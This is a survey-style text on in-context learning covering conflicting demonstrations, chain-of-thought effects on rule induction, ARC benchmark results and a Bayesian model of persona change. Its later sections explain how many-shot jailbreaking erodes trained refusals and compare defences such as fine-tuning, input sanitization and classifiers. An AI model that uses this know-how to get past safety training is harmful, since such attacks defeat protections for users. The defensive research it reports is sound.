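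The obvious remedy is to include demonstrations for which the possible rules give different answers. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous sets of demonstrations with sets of the same size that identified the intended relation, such as the link between a company and its founder. A demonstration naming a founder who is also the chief executive, for instance, would fit either relation. The identifying sets consistently gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. But choosing such examples requires some idea of which other rules might fit, and a defender may not know which feature an attacker has picked.

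### One wrong demonstration among several

Demonstrations can also contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, 2026) gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models arithmetic problems with a question mark in place of the operator. For example, "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8" show that the mark means plus. They then changed the result of one demonstration to fit a different operator, such as minus in "7 ? 2 = 5". In a second task, an invented word stood for a colour in all but one of the demonstrations.

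The prompts contained four, six or eight demonstrations, so the correct rule always had a majority of at least three to one. By the formula above, a learner with ε = 0.1 and no prior preference would favour the majority rule by at least 81 to 1. Yet a single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the operator task, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's operator 81% of the time, so the model was not simply confused.

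The damage depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared, although each demonstration provided equally good evidence. To find out why, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operator in the models' internal activations. The classifiers detected both the correct and the wrong operator in the early and middle layers. The researchers also converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. A clear prediction appeared only in the late layers. Near the output, the correct operator's probability was 0.53 when all the demonstrations agreed. With one wrong demonstration, that probability was 0.39, and the wrong operator's was 0.22.

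Jiao and colleagues therefore propose that some heads create the conflict and others fail to resolve it. To find the first group, which they call "vulnerability heads", they multiplied two quantities for each head and demonstration:

vulnerability = A × ‖o′ − o‖ / ‖o‖

A is the head's average attention to the demonstration from the position just before the answer. The vectors o and o′ are the head's outputs before and after the demonstration becomes wrong. A high score means the head attends strongly to one position and its output changes a lot when the content there changes. High-scoring heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. "Susceptible heads" are those whose support for the correct operator over the wrong one drops most when the wrong demonstration appears. They are mostly in the late layers.

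Disabling five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong demonstration, while disabling random heads lowered it. The largest improvements were 11.1% for vulnerability heads and 10.3% for susceptible heads, but 18 of the 24 results were below 5%. These figures are relative, so a 5% improvement would raise accuracy from 60% to 63%. The heads contribute to the errors, but most of the lost accuracy remains unexplained.

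Ten of the 20 most susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were the same in both tasks, but only four of the 20 most vulnerable heads were. This suggests that the way models resolve conflicts is more general across tasks than the way they detect them. In the accuracy tests, the models were told to think step by step, so the errors did not come from implicit inference alone.

### Noise and newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested larger amounts of noise in *Patterns Over Principles*. Models received ten examples of a cipher or an operation on lists, wrote the rule as a short program, and passed only if the program worked on ten new inputs. The prompt warned that some examples might be wrong. On list operations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.9% with clean examples to 26.1% when three of the ten were wrong. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, one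 wrong example cut DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 50.0% to 24.3% but raised GPT-4o's from 68.3% to 75.3%.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, solved 65 of 100 tasks on the Atbash cipher (which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on), both with clean examples and with one wrong example in ten. With the wrong examples included, however, it failed 15 tasks that it had solved before and solved 15 that it had failed. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. In the failed cases that Li and colleagues inspected, DeepSeek-R1 still treated Atbash as a shift of the alphabet, the more familiar cipher. Being able to write out its reasoning thus did not remove the model's preference for familiar rules.

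*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a game where the player tries to discover a hidden rule about words by proposing examples and learning whether they fit. Reasoning models generally did better than instruction-tuned ones, but no model came close to optimal play. In games they lost, models were significantly more likely to propose rules about the surface form of words instead of their meaning. These experiments are too different from Si and colleagues' to show whether current models have the same preferences as GPT-3.

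The most successful players in *FALSIFYBENCH* looked for examples that would disprove their own hypothesis. For the reviews at the start of this section, that would mean asking for the label of "The best pasta in town". A model that answers from a fixed prompt cannot request more labels and must rely on demonstrations someone else chose.

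## Inferring a pattern with and without written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can state a candidate rule, test it on each demonstration and drop it if it fails. A model that answers at once has to do all of this inside the network. Yet when researchers compared the two approaches on the ordinary language models of early 2025, chain of thought usually made the answers worse, even though it helps with maths problems.

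### Sixteen models and nine kinds of puzzle

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 8,594 items from nine datasets. In each item, a definite rule connects the inputs to the outputs. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked the model to reason first. Both contained the same demonstrations, without worked reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

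| Dataset | Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of coloured cells | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | Transform a smaller grid | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row of cells | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Supply the missing symbol in a pattern | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into sequences of actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
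| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented languages | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| COGS | Turn English sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Turn English sentences into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answers were more accurate than chain-of-thought answers by an average of 5.10 percentage points, roughly 30% against 25%. Chain of thought was more accurate in only 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. It hurt larger models less, though not reliably. For example, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on List Function by 3.4 points but lowered it on COGS by 16.8. Two other, more elaborate ways of prompting for reasoning did even worse, trailing direct answers by 8.02 and 9.64 points.

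Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of demonstrations on COGS and List Function, from 3 to 15. Direct answering's lead over chain of thought widened as they added more, which means chain of thought benefited less from the extra examples.

### Sonnets, countdowns and relocated reasoning

One possible cause is that written reasoning puts a few hundred tokens between the demonstrations and the answer, and this distance could weaken the pattern the model would otherwise continue. To test the effect of distance without reasoning, Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering. In one version the models recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, and in the other they counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. This filler was about 150 to 1,200 tokens long, while real chains of thought were typically 150 to 500.

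Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, so distance alone lowers accuracy somewhat. But on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after the filler than after reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer. Something in the reasoning itself must therefore also have lowered accuracy.

In the next experiment, Zheng and colleagues kept the reasoning but moved it so that it no longer separated the demonstrations from the answer. They collected each model's own reasoning, used GPT-4o-mini to remove the final answer, placed the rest before the demonstrations and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain of thought but lower than with plain direct answering. The researchers attribute the improvement to the shorter distance between the demonstrations and the answer, but some of it may come from removing wrong answers the model had already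 given.

### Right answers from wrong rules

Solving one of these items by reasoning takes two stages, finding the rule and applying it. Zheng and colleagues tested the stages separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. To test rule-finding, they asked a model only to write down the rule, and to test application, they gave it the true rule and asked it to apply that rule to the query. The List Function rules were short Python programs, which the researchers could check by running them. A language model graded the MiniSCAN rules and agreed with human graders 97.22% of the time.

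The models were consistently worse at finding rules than at applying them. On List Function, they succeeded at both stages on about as many items as they solved with chain of thought, as one would expect if chain of thought simply runs the two stages in order. On MiniSCAN, they succeeded at both stages on only 5.32% of items but solved 16.65% with chain of thought. At least 11.33 of those 16.65 percentage points, or about two thirds of the correct answers, therefore came from items where the model had failed at least one stage.

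In one example from List Function, the true rule was to keep everything after the first zero, so 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 became 41, 0, 89. Llama-3.1-405B wrote that the rule selects numbers according to whether they are smaller than the number before them, and it wrote a program to implement that rule. For the query 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, the program returns 89, 21, 53, 40. The model instead answered 53, 40, 93, which is correct but does not follow from the rule it had just written.

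Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model answering with chain of thought uses two routes. The explicit route relies on the rule the model writes down, while the implicit route resembles direct answering and continues inside the network as the model writes. To estimate each route's share, the researchers took the items the model got right with chain of thought and checked whether it had written the correct rule and whether it had answered correctly when asked directly. Items with a wrong rule but a correct direct answer outnumbered items with a correct rule but a wrong direct answer by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

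These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose chain of thought gets 100 items right, and on those items direct answering succeeds 80% of the time and the model independently writes the correct rule 40% of the time. The rule would then be wrong and the direct answer right on 0.6 × 80 = 48 items, while the rule would be right and the direct answer wrong on 0.4 × 20 = 8. This 6-to-1 ratio arises only because direct answering succeeds more often than rule-writing, so it doesn't show which route produced any particular answer.

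The three results also come from three different prompts, so a model that wrote a wrong rule when asked for a rule may have reasoned its way to a better one when asked for the answer. The Llama example does not have this problem, because the wrong program and the right answer are in the same output. Following the program would have given a different result, so the written rule did not determine the answer. The model may still have used useful parts of a partly wrong explanation, though, so the example does not show that it reached the answer by the computation it uses when answering directly.

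Settling the matter for one answer would take an intervention while the model is producing it. Researchers could swap the written rule for another and see whether the answer follows, or disable the heads that carry a demonstrated task and see whether the correct answers with wrong rules disappear. Zheng and colleagues measured only outputs. (The same gap between written reasoning and answer complicates any attempt to audit poisoned reasoning, which comes up with ICLAttack.)

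### Artificial grammars

Psychologists have known of a similar effect in people for decades. Volunteers who study strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar can often tell which new strings fit the grammar, but can't say how they know. In some but not all experiments, telling volunteers to look for explicit rules made their judgments worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*.

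The grammars consist of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and a word is the series of letters along a path from start to finish. A very small grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then an S. It would produce TS, TPS and TPPS, but not TPXS. Liu and colleagues generated 100 larger grammars. For each one, the prompt contained 15 words that the grammar allows, and the model judged 44 new words one at a time. Half of the new words belonged to the grammar and the other half were words with one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

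| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23.1 points when it used chain of thought. This is better evidence of the effect of written reasoning than the study's most quoted figure, a 36.3-point gap between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview, an early reasoning model (57.7%), on a sample of 440 problems. That gap compares two different models, because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Chain of thought also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, and prompts that steered models towards methods better suited to statistical patterns recovered only a little of the loss.

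Liu and colleagues suggest that complicated grammars and rules with arbitrary exceptions are hard to put into words, unlike broad, simple patterns. In another of their experiments, models had to learn a set of labels that mostly followed a general rule, and they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to get every label right when they used chain of thought. People who have to explain their observations are also slower to learn patterns with exceptions. If writing out its reasoning pushes a model towards the broad rule, it strengthens the preference for simple rules that Deora and colleagues found in GPT-4.

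The study adapted six tasks that people do worse on when they think aloud. Chain of thought consistently made models do worse on three of them. On the other three its effects were mixed, and it generally helped models spot logical inconsistencies.

Two studies found that extended thinking has similarly uneven effects on tasks other than rule-finding. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions where the first intuition was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer thinking to failure on questions about what other people believe. Difficult questions may prompt longer thinking, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length probably causes some of them. Neither study tests whether a model can infer a rule from demonstrations, so they add only indirect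 support.

### Steps that cannot be skipped

A theoretical result helps explain why written steps are indispensable on some problems and dispensable on others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analysed a task in which each input is a row of numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden selection of them. Suppose the selection is the second, fourth, sixth and eighth numbers:

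y = x₂ · x₄ · x₆ · x₈

Knowing three of these numbers gives no information about whether y is 1 or −1, because y depends on all four jointly. This is an interaction of order 4. A model that first writes out x₂ · x₄ and x₆ · x₈, and then multiplies the results, needs only interactions of order 2.

For a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a context of m positions, the number of training examples n needed to learn an interaction of order r grows at least as

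n ∝ m^(2(r − 1))

apart from a logarithmic factor. With m = 16, this gives 16² = 256 for order 2 and 16⁶, or nearly 17 million, for order 4. The constants are unknown, so only the comparison means anything. By contrast, a model can jump from "Louvre" to "Europe" without writing "Paris" or "France", because the two words are directly associated.

In these terms, artificial-grammar strings may be easy to judge without written reasoning. Changing one letter often creates a pair of neighbouring letters that never occurs in the 15 examples, and a pair is an interaction of order 2. A list transformation that requires several operations in sequence is more like the product. But the theorem is about what a very small network can learn in training, so applying it to how a large model behaves in use is a guess.

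### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI

Zheng and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main experiment because these models could not answer directly. They tested three of them separately on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models that answered directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning (26.5%), but used roughly 13 times as many tokens. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

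ARC, the first dataset in the table above, provides the best record of what has happened since. François Chollet introduced it in 2019, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the transformation and produce the exact output for a new grid. In one task, the input has two panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the cells filled in both. The puzzles need almost no factual knowledge, so they come close to a pure test of rule induction (inferring a rule from examples).

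In the early-2025 comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro got the highest score on ARC, 17.25%, by answering directly. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The finding no longer holds as a general claim about language models. Models can now write long reasoning and still score almost perfectly on the kind of puzzle where written reasoning once seemed to do the most harm. But prompting the ordinary models of early 2025 to reason briefly did make them worse at inferring patterns. The ARC scores don't show whether current models would do even better by answering directly. Testing this would require running the same model on the same items with its reasoning on and off, ideally on MiniSCAN and the artificial grammars as well as on ARC. ARC also allows two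 attempts at each output, and newer models may have trained on many similar puzzles.

Opus 5 shows signs of such training on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed the model. The Decoder describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

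Results on ARC have probably improved partly because newer systems check their rules. A system from the company Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*, runs and tests the code it writes, then fixes any errors. This helps with finding the rule, which was the weakest stage in the 2025 experiments. For instance, Llama's wrong program outputs 18, 41, 89 for the first demonstration instead of 41, 0, 89, so running it once would have exposed the mistake.

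The winning scores in the ARC Prize, an annual competition, have risen just as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. But these entries are poor evidence about in-context learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits the top entries of that year with progress in test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on the puzzles, and Faisal mentions similar adaptation in 2026.

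ARC-AGI-3 gives no demonstrations. The player enters a game without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when extra software carried its reasoning over from move to move, and 70.3% under the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. A longer record of earlier reasoning helps here because the agent gathers its own evidence and needs to remember what it has already tried. Extra text got in the way in the 2025 experiments, where a fixed set of demonstrations in the prompt contained all the evidence.

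### Repeated computation without words

Chain of thought gives a transformer extra computation with every token it writes. A network can also get extra computation by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces any output. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers rules this way. The system is not a transformer, and with 150 million weights it is tiny by current standards.

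BDH-CQ reads the demonstrations one at a time and updates a memory S after each, with its weights unchanged. Once it has read all K of them, it encodes the query x in a workspace H and revises the workspace R times before decoding an answer:

H₀ = E(x, S_K)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S_K), for r = 0, …, R − 1

ŷ = G(H_R)

E, F and G are parts of the trained network. F is the same at every step, so a larger R adds computation without adding weights. The network does not turn any intermediate state into text.

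On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the system solved 29.5% with two attempts per output, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per task. The best language models score far higher, but GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored only 34.2% at $0.040 per task, about 57 times the cost. A later price cut reduced that to about 11 times. Accuracy rose from 21% to 27% to 29.5% as Engdahl and colleagues increased internal computation. In a second comparison, the system solved 111 tasks on its minimum setting and 118 on its standard setting, a difference small enough to be chance.

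The result shows that a network can infer an unfamiliar visual rule from demonstrations and apply it without written reasoning. It reveals little about what happens inside a large language model, since BDH-CQ trained on ARC-style puzzles and handles nothing else. BDH-CQ also has no version that reasons in words for comparison. Pathway, the company that developed it, has kept the exact update rules secret.

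BDH-CQ can solve a query without having found the rule. ConceptARC, a related set of 160 tasks, has three test inputs per task. A system that has inferred the right rule and can carry it out should get all three right. BDH-CQ got all three right on 95 tasks, one or two right on 52, and none right on 13. This inconsistency is more striking because ConceptARC was part of its training data.

To find where the rules failed, Engdahl and colleagues generated new puzzles after training. The system perfectly learned up to eight arbitrary colour substitutions at once. It could either mirror or move a small pattern correctly on all 72 test outputs, but could do both together on only 47. It had no trouble rotating and moving a pattern together.

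In another puzzle, the system had to sort coloured bars by length after demonstrations with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars, but solved 8 of 24 cases with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a follow-up with 24 eight-bar inputs, it solved none when all the demonstrations were short and 13 when the prompt included one with eight bars. For rules about shapes nested five deep, one demonstration at that depth raised the score from 19 to 24 out of 24.

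## How many examples it takes to change a model's persona

Some changes in a language model's behaviour take a single demonstration, while others take dozens. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning attribute the difference to how probable the behaviour was before the model read any examples and how much evidence each example adds. Personality questionnaires are convenient for studying both because the model answers only yes or no, and researchers can measure its probability for each answer.

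### Inferring a latent concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that models acquire in-context learning by learning to continue coherent documents. A biography, for instance, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that has recognized a text as a biography can predict the next words better, even if the word "biography" never appears. In this example, the type of document is a *latent concept*, a hidden variable that shapes the text. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model infers the concept the examples share and answers "Polish".

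Each possible concept c gives its own probability for an answer y. The model's prediction is the average of these, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt x:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) p(c | x), summed over the concepts c

With only two concepts, c and c′, Bayes' rule gives the weight of c as

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / [p(x | c) p(c) + p(x | c′) p(c′)]

Dividing this by the same expression for c′ and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

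log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log odds of c after the model has read the prompt. The first term on the right is the log odds before reading it, and the second is the evidence. If the examples are independent, the evidence is the sum of their individual contributions. Ten examples that are each twice as likely under c as under c′ multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, enough to overcome starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against c.

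Prompts differ from training documents, though. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can, so every join between examples supplies some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the predictor still settles on the right concept and gives the best possible answers, as long as the information in each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the joins. Longer examples make this easier. The inputs count as evidence, as does their pairing with labels, which fits the finding that randomly labelled demonstrations can still help.

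The proof assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof therefore does not establish the result for arbitrary natural-language prompts.

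Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When all the training text came from one concept, in-context learning failed. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention heads, did better than the transformers. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, it reached 95.8%, while the largest transformer reached 84.7%. The LSTM's structure resembles a hidden Markov model, which may have given it an advantage.

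The transformers failed on prompts from concepts outside the five they were trained on. The regression networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on few rules had the same weakness, so the narrow training data may be the cause. Still, the theory is most convincing as an account of task recognition, in which the prompt identifies something the model already knows. It suits personas well, since ordinary text contains the opinions of many kinds of people.

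### A formula for changing personas

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised in March 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula with four adjustable numbers. They tested it on questionnaires for five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each item asks whether the model would make a certain statement. "Yes" matches the persona on half the items and "no" on the other half, so a model cannot adopt the persona by agreeing with everything. The prompts contained up to 128 items, answered to match the persona.

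Let c be the persona and c′ its absence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-likelihood of a concept falls in proportion to the number of answers that contradict it. No answer in the prompt contradicts the persona, while all N contradict its absence, so the evidence for the persona should grow in proportion to N. In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones. The researchers therefore multiply the evidence by N^(−α), which turns N into N^(1−α). The complete formula is

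log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of examples in the prompt |
| b | Log odds of the persona with no examples and no steering |
| γ | Strength of the evidence from the examples |
| α | How quickly further examples lose value (at 0, all count equally) |
| m | Strength and direction of activation steering |
| a | Change in the log odds for each unit of steering |

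*Activation steering* means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. To find the vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues took the average activations for answers that matched the persona and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They multiplied the vector by m before adding it, so a negative m steers the model away from the persona. In the formula, steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the examples are, so the researchers interpret it as a change to the model's prior belief.

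The log odds give the probability of a matching answer through

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Take b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and m = 0. These values are only illustrative, but they make the arithmetic easy, since the log odds become √N − 6:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of a matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

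The first example raises the log odds by 1 and the 36th by only 0.08. Yet the probability rises by just 12 percentage points over the first 16 examples and by 38 over the next 20. When a probability is close to zero, even a large change in the log odds barely changes it. A model can therefore appear unaffected by a series of examples and then change its answers quite suddenly.

The midpoint, where both answers are equally likely, is at

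N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With b = −4 instead of −6, the number of examples needed falls from 36 to 16. Steering can have the same effect. If a = 2, one unit of steering raises the log odds from −6 to −4 with no examples in the prompt.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and persona, they combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination. They left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula's four numbers to the remaining data, and predicted the missing averages. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The predicted midpoints were also close, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and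 Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The fit was equally good for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, but this model began to match the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models were likely to express anyway, such as an interest in science.

The formula was fitted to results for every prompt length, because the data held out for testing differed from the rest in steering strength, not in the number of examples. These figures therefore don't show that the formula can predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of ten. Beyond a certain steering strength, the models' answers drifted towards chance, even with many examples in the prompt. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

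### What safety training changes

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that many examples of unwanted behaviour in a prompt can weaken a model's trained refusals. In terms of the formula, how well safety training protects against this depends on which of the numbers it changes:

| Change to the illustrative values | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| None (b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5) | 36 examples |
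| Lower starting odds (b = −12) | 144 examples |
| Weaker evidence (γ = 0.5) | 144 examples |
| Faster loss of value (α = 0.75) | 1,296 examples |
| No evidence from examples (γ = 0) | Never |

The value of b affects the starting odds but not the rate of updating. When b falls from −6 to −12, the probability of the unwanted answer to a prompt without examples drops from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 160,000. The model would look much safer in a test with short prompts, but undoing the training would take only four times as many examples.

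Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, argue that real safety training mostly works this way. They use a similar formula, in which the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, scaled by a coefficient for how much each one counts. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model started with lower odds of unsafe behaviour, but the estimated probability of the unsafe concept still approached 1 with enough examples.

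This evidence is weaker than it appears. If tuning had also halved the rate of updating, the probability would still have approached 1, only later. The result therefore shows only that the rate stayed above zero. It also comes from a single pair of models.

Arora and colleagues' experiments with artificial text show that developers' training can alter more than a model's prior. They took small transformers trained on five concepts and trained them further on just one. The prior for that concept rose suddenly once the extra training passed a certain amount, which was greater for larger models. With enough of this training, the models also got worse at predicting text from the other four concepts, which a change in the prior alone would not cause. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one text over another, changed the predictions for all five concepts. Arora and colleagues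 suggest that developers' training changes little beyond the prior in real models because it uses much less computation than the original training.

### Defences against many unwanted examples

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples they needed to work, as a change in starting odds would. Methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

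In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got better results from fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 texts, some showing the model recovering with a refusal or a polite answer and others containing ordinary conversations and number puzzles. They also tested *input sanitization*, in which the service removes certain formatting markers from a user's text. The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after prompts with 48 unwanted examples (28 for the third set of questions).

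| Test | No defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insulting the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

The fine-tuning data came from the same sources as the first set of questions and the insults, so the results on the second and third sets show that the training carried over to other material. Sanitization alone worked well on harmful questions but did not prevent most of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because such a small model had trouble interpreting the altered prompts. If so, sanitization would help larger models less.

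Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the logarithm of the model's loss on the unwanted answer against the logarithm of the number of examples to see whether fine-tuning had changed how fast the model updates. A downward slope means the answer becomes more likely as examples accumulate. Anil and colleagues had found that fine-tuning raised this line without making it less steep. In the new experiment, the slope for insults went from −0.013 per doubling of the examples to 0.001, which is almost flat. Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differed because their training data included sanitized prompts. Without those prompts, the protection did not extend beyond the training set.

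On the first set of harmful questions, however, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the unwanted answers would begin to return at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They could not check this because they treated the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, as only 8,192 tokens. Anthropic describes its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens. The defence holds over 48 examples, which is a very small test by that standard, although training on longer prompts might extend its range.

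Fine-tuning against unwanted examples had modest side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was just as good at inferring from examples how to track whether a count was odd or even. Its score on a standard conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which was not a significant difference. In long ordinary conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists, but Claude rated both models' replies equally appropriate when it judged them one at a time.

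Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence, using vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. The vectors either had no useful effect or disrupted ordinary in-context learning. The persona results used vectors for the behaviour itself, so the two findings do not conflict.

Newer models also have safeguards outside the network. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also describes classifiers that block certain requests, including some harmless ones. A classifier can stop a harmful exchange even if the examples in the prompt have changed how the model would have answered, so a good result for the whole system is only weak evidence of how quickly the model itself updates on examples.

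### Does the network compute probabilities of concepts?

A close fit between a Bayesian formula and a model's behaviour does not show that the network carries out Bayesian inference, because other formulas fit about as well. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues had an average error of 0.163, relative to the average probability. Three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better on artificial text when the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. Even so, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

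Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. Suppose 100 prompts contain 64 examples each. The average probability of the matching answer is 0.88 if the model gives it a probability of 0.88 every time, but also if the model is certain of the matching answer on 88 prompts and certain of the opposite on 12. Only the first pattern looks like a learner with a stable belief that grows with the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results.

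The steering experiments are stronger evidence than the curve alone because they intervene inside the network. The steering vector has to act on something more abstract than the answer word, since a constant push towards "yes" would help on half the persona items and hurt on the other half. It could be acting on a representation of the persona, though that representation need not be a probability. A model's probability of answering "yes" always depends on the difference between two output scores, so anything that shifts that difference by a constant will add to the log odds, with or without a belief.

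Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a pattern that any Bayesian learner must show if it treats the order of the examples as irrelevant. Suppose such a learner considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees one head. The probability of a second head is 2/3. If the second flip is a head, the probability for the third rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, the probability falls to 1/2. The average is unchanged:

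(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

A learner that samples the second flip from its own probabilities should therefore make the same prediction, on average, as one that skips it. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model's predictions drift as it processes data it generated itself, it is treating that data as new information.

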